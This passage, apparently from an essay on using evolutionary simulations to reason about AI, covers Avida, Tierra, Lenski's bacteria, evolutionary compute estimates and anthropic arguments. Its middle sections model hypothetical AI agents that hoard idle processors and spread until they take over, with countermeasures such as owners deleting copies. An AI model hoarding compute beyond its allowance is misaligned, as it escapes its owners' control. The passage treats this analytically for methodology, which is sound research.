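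The philosopher Robert Pennock argues in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007) that a simulation always captures some relevant property of the original and omits another, and that what counts as relevant depends on the purpose. Tierra and Avida therefore simulate the evolution of organisms in one sense and are instances of evolution in another.

Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock gave simulations a more modest role in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments* (2000), treating them as a kind of thought experiment. Unlike in an ordinary thought experiment, nobody can see how the conclusion follows from the premises, because a computer has carried out the steps. Researchers then have to explain the result before they can learn much from it.

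In *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds*, Bullock explains why simulated results often don't carry over. Someone who solves a problem's equations by hand might find that a strategy is stable whenever *a* is less than *b*, while someone who simulates the same problem gets many data points and still has to find that rule in them. Because the simulation already works, researchers are tempted to explore it as if it were a second world. Bullock's example is John Casti's proposal to replay a Super Bowl in a football video game to find out whether the result was a fluke. The replays would mostly measure how the video game's designers had rated the two teams.

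The two sides disagree less than they seem to. An Avida run is an experiment on Avida programs, and its results are facts about those programs. It becomes a thought experiment when someone uses it to draw conclusions about anything else.

Parke argues that calling a study an experiment doesn't establish what can be inferred from it, because the same experiment can support inferences that need different premises. In three of Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*, the mutation rate rose about a hundredfold over 10,000 generations, as genes that raise it spread alongside useful mutations. Researchers concluded that the same could happen in wild *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. That inference relies partly on the wild bacteria being close relatives of the laboratory ones.

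In another of Lenski's results, average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, grew by more than 25% in the next 100 and then levelled off again. Researchers suggested that rare useful mutations, each sweeping through a population, might also explain sudden changes in the fossil record. That inference depends on whether the ancient populations had used up their existing variation and whether useful mutations were rare, not on how closely those populations were related to *E. coli*.

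Inferences from digital organisms to AI mostly have to be of this kind, because a list of Avida instructions and a network with billions of weights have little in common except that both are software.

### Real evolution can be unrepresentative

Ray's experiments with program length in Tierra show that a simulated result doesn't carry over to AI just because the simulation is real evolution. When programs got equal slices of processor time, short ones won, and when he favoured large programs, very long ones evolved. Both populations evolved by natural selection, yet each would have been a bad guide to the other, even though they differed in only one setting, and AI development differs from Tierra in many more ways.

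A result is most likely to carry over if it depends only on features that the simulation and the real system share. Winfield describes teams of ten robots that gained fitness by pushing tokens to a nest. A robot could push small tokens alone, but large ones needed several robots. Teams of unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, while teams of relatives evolved to push the large ones together, at a cost to each individual. This agreed with Hamilton's rule, under which altruism evolves when relatedness multiplied by the benefit to the receiver exceeds the cost to the giver. If the benefit is 6 and the cost is 2, a relatedness of 0.5 is enough (0.5 × 6 = 3), but 0.25 is not (0.25 × 6 = 1.5). The rule depends only on these three quantities, so it can hold for wheeled robots as well as for ants.

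Canino-Koning and colleagues give an example from Avida, where programs that copy themselves slowly but tolerate mutations can beat faster, more fragile ones when mutation rates are high. For instance, if a fast program makes ten copies an hour and 30% work, it leaves three working copies, while a slower one that makes six, of which 70% work, leaves 4.2. Later laboratory work tested this finding in phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Testing a digital result in a very different system gives better evidence that it is general than another hundred runs in Avida would.

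Winfield compares a model with its target using seven questions from Barbara Webb, who studies robot models of animals. They cover how clearly the researchers identify the target, what the model's basic units are, how many real systems it applies to, how much detail it includes, how faithful its mechanisms are, how well its behaviour matches the target's, and what it is made of. Winfield rates the altruism experiment as abstract but closely matched in behaviour, so missing detail isn't always a fault.

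The question about mechanisms is probably the most important one for AI. In Tierra, no engineer inspects a program before release, and a simulation that leaves out this step could still match the industry's past behaviour by luck.

### Four inferences from one model

Someone might use a simulated result to argue that something can happen, that a condition causes it, that it happens at a certain rate, or that it will happen at a certain time. Each inference needs premises that the simulation can't supply. One such inference is that competition for computing power favours agents that hoard it by holding on to processors they aren't using.

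In a simple invented model, agents need processors to copy themselves. Paying for idle processors slows hoarders down in normal generations, but during a shortage the spare capacity lets them carry on:

| Generation | Copies left by an ordinary agent | Copies left by a hoarder | Hoarders' odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| Shortage | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.67 |

If a share q of generations have shortages, the logarithm of the hoarders' odds changes per generation by an average of

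q ln(1.0/0.6) + (1 − q) ln(1.1/1.2)

This is positive, and hoarders take over in the long run, if q is above about 15%.

A single run in which agents that hoard processors take over shows that this can happen under the model's rules. To conclude that real agents could do the same, researchers must show that those agents can acquire processors, keep them idle and pass the habit on to their copies. A cloud provider that took back idle processors every hour would prevent this. Huneman (2014) similarly argues that evolutionary simulations offer only candidate explanations for real patterns. Developers can still use a candidate explanation to decide what to look for. A run without hoarding is less informative, because the designer may have left out an action that hoarding requires.

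To test whether shortages cause hoarders to take over, researchers could run the same simulated population with and without shortages. If hoarders took over only with shortages, the shortages would be the cause in the simulation. That conclusion carries over to a real system only if nothing there cancels the effect. For example, if owners find and delete a fifth of the hoarders' copies, hoarders take over only when more than 52% of generations have shortages. If owners delete half, hoarders do worse than ordinary agents even during a shortage. With LLM agents, researchers would also have to rule out training data as the cause of the hoarding.

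How often an outcome occurs in a simulation depends on which worlds the researcher chooses to simulate. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 worlds, with shortage rates spread evenly from 0 to 40%. Hoarders are favoured in about 64 of them. If the rates range only from 0 to 20%, hoarders are favoured in about 27, even though the agents are identical. Such a percentage carries over to real AI only if the simulated conditions are as common in the simulation as they are in reality. Someone could measure shortage rates across many data centres, but the AI industry as a whole has only one history, so there is no similar way to measure how common industry-wide conditions are.

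Predicting when hoarders will make up half the population also requires knowing their starting share and the length of a generation. If they start at 1% and a fifth of generations have shortages, they typically reach half after about 141 generations. That takes under five months for agents that copy themselves daily, but 47 years if each generation is a new commercial model, released every four months. Both figures assume that hoarders already exist and that nobody changes the rules in the meantime. The second assumption is hard to believe over 47 years.

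### Calibrating and checking a model

To calibrate a simulation, researchers choose its settings so that its output matches records of the real system. For AI, these records could include the family trees of models on Hugging Face. To study hoarding, researchers would also need logs of how long agents held idle processors and how many copies each version left.

Different models can fit the same record, so a good fit alone does not show that a simulated result carries over to real AI. In the invented model, shortages in 20% of generations make the hoarders' odds grow by about 3.3% per generation. Shortages in 57% of generations would produce the same growth if owners also deleted a fifth of the hoarders' copies. If owners stopped deleting copies, the odds in this second version would grow by about 29% per generation, rather than the 3.3% in the first. Counting the real shortages would show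 which version was right.

Researchers can also hold back a later period of the history. For example, they could fit a simulation to the Hugging Face records up to the end of 2024 and use it to predict which model families grew in 2025. This is a harder test than holding back random models, whose siblings would remain in the data and reveal much of the answer. The prediction should also beat a simple rule, such as assuming that every family keeps growing at the previous year's rate. If the simulation contains LLM agents, the test period has to be later than their training data, or they may recall what happened instead of predicting it.

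A model that predicts well may still fail after the rules change. Bullock warns that some researchers settle for matching past data when they can't explain why their model behaves as it does. Such a model might accurately predict the growth of hoarding until a cloud provider started charging more for idle processors.

Adding detail may not help either. Bullock draws on the biologist Richard Levins, who argued in 1966 that no manageable model can maximise precision, realism and generality at once. A simulation that included every company, chip order and safety test might be realistic, but its results would be hard to explain.

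It is more practical to vary the uncertain assumptions one at a time. In the invented model, small changes in the shortage rate make a large difference to the timing:

| Generations with a shortage | Typical time for hoarders to go from 1% to half |
|---|---|
| 10% | Never, because they decline |
| 16% | About 530 generations |
| 20% | About 141 generations |
| 30% | About 50 generations |

A forecaster who knew only that the rate was between 10% and 20% could not say whether hoarders would ever take over. But more frequent shortages help hoarders in every row of the table, so that conclusion is much more reliable than a predicted date for the takeover.

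Simulations with LLM agents have rarely passed checks like these. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews social simulations of this kind and finds that many studies relied only on subjective judgements of whether the agents' behaviour was believable. Even the most rigorous checks did not adequately show that the simulations represented real societies. Believability is an especially poor test for LLM agents because language models have learned to write like people, so their messages can be convincing even if the simulated society as a whole does not behave like a real one.

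### Re-running natural evolution

Some researchers have proposed a much larger simulation. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so a computer that simulated enough of natural selection might produce it again. The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec both took human evolution as a sign that engineers could build human-level AI, though not necessarily by evolving it.

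Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) estimates how much computing power it would take to simulate a billion years of animal brains in one year. It starts with 10^19 insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplies by ten to include other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Running these a billion times faster than real time is equivalent to running 10^34 neurons in real time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second, while a highly detailed one takes up to about 10^10.

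Their estimate was between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, although the lower end works out nearer 10^34 from their own figures. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16. Ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, and at that rate the fastest supercomputer would have reached only about 10^31 after another century.

Shulman and Bostrom expected that engineers could evolve intelligence with far less computation. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other things, such as immune systems and the parasites they fight. But they could not tell whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the estimate barely narrows down when such a project might become possible.

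Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in her 2020 report on AI timelines, which treats computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress, according to Epoch AI. She assumed that an average of 10^21 animals were alive at once, each with a nematode-like brain performing 10^4 operations per second. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, this comes to 10^41 operations. Doing them all in one year would take about 3 × 10^33 operations per second, which is within Shulman and Bostrom's range. Cotra gave this estimate only a 10% weight in her overall forecast.

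In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) objects that brains need a world to respond to, and that Cotra left out the computation for simulating one. He estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 operations per second. One such world shared by all the animals would add almost nothing to Cotra's total, but if each worm needed its own, the total would be about 50 million times larger.

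Shulman and Bostrom also left out the environment, but they thought an artificial one designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. Nobody knows how simple such an environment could be, so Sempere's objection makes the estimate less certain but doesn't show that it is too low. These calculations are now mainly of historical interest, because developers built today's language models by training networks, not by repeating evolution from worms onwards.

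### What human existence can show

The argument from natural evolution also assumes that intelligence didn't evolve through extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities, one in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence and one in which only one in 10^1000 does. In both cases, anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observer selection effect, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth may not help us tell which possibility is true.

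Whether it helps depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose a fair coin toss creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in their own numbered room. Someone learns that they are in one of the first ten rooms and wonders how the coin landed.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who exists. All of the ten people would be in the first ten rooms, but only 1% of the thousand would be, so someone who sees that they are in one of those rooms should consider heads 100 times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour possibilities in which more observers exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before anyone sees a room number, so the two effects cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

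The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. If there is any chance at all that infinitely many observers like us exist, the assumption makes it certain that they do. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, human existence doesn't help us tell whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so we need other evidence.

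Animals outside the human line of descent provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use, and crows and elephants are also impressively intelligent. Human observers could have existed without any of these animals, so the animals' intelligence suggests that evolving fairly clever brains from simple nervous systems is not extremely difficult. But they all inherited neurons from that ancestor, and the origin of neurons may have been the step that required luck. These animals also don't show how hard it was to get from fairly clever brains to human intelligence.

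The timing of human evolution is also evidence about how many hard steps intelligence requires. Suppose there are n hard steps in sequence, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the planets where all n steps succeed in time, the share that finish within the first fraction x of the habitable period is about x^n. Humans appeared roughly 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. With three hard steps, 51% of successful planets would finish at least this early, compared with 21% for seven steps and only about 1% for 20, so a very large number of hard steps is unlikely.

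The timing sets no upper limit on how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error and only the successes are reported. Even a lock that would normally take a million years takes, on average, only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful attempts. Similarly, a single evolutionary step could have been extremely improbable without the timing showing it. If only one planet in a million gets past such a step, re-running evolution would take about a million attempts on average, and Cotra's 10^41 operations would become 10^47.
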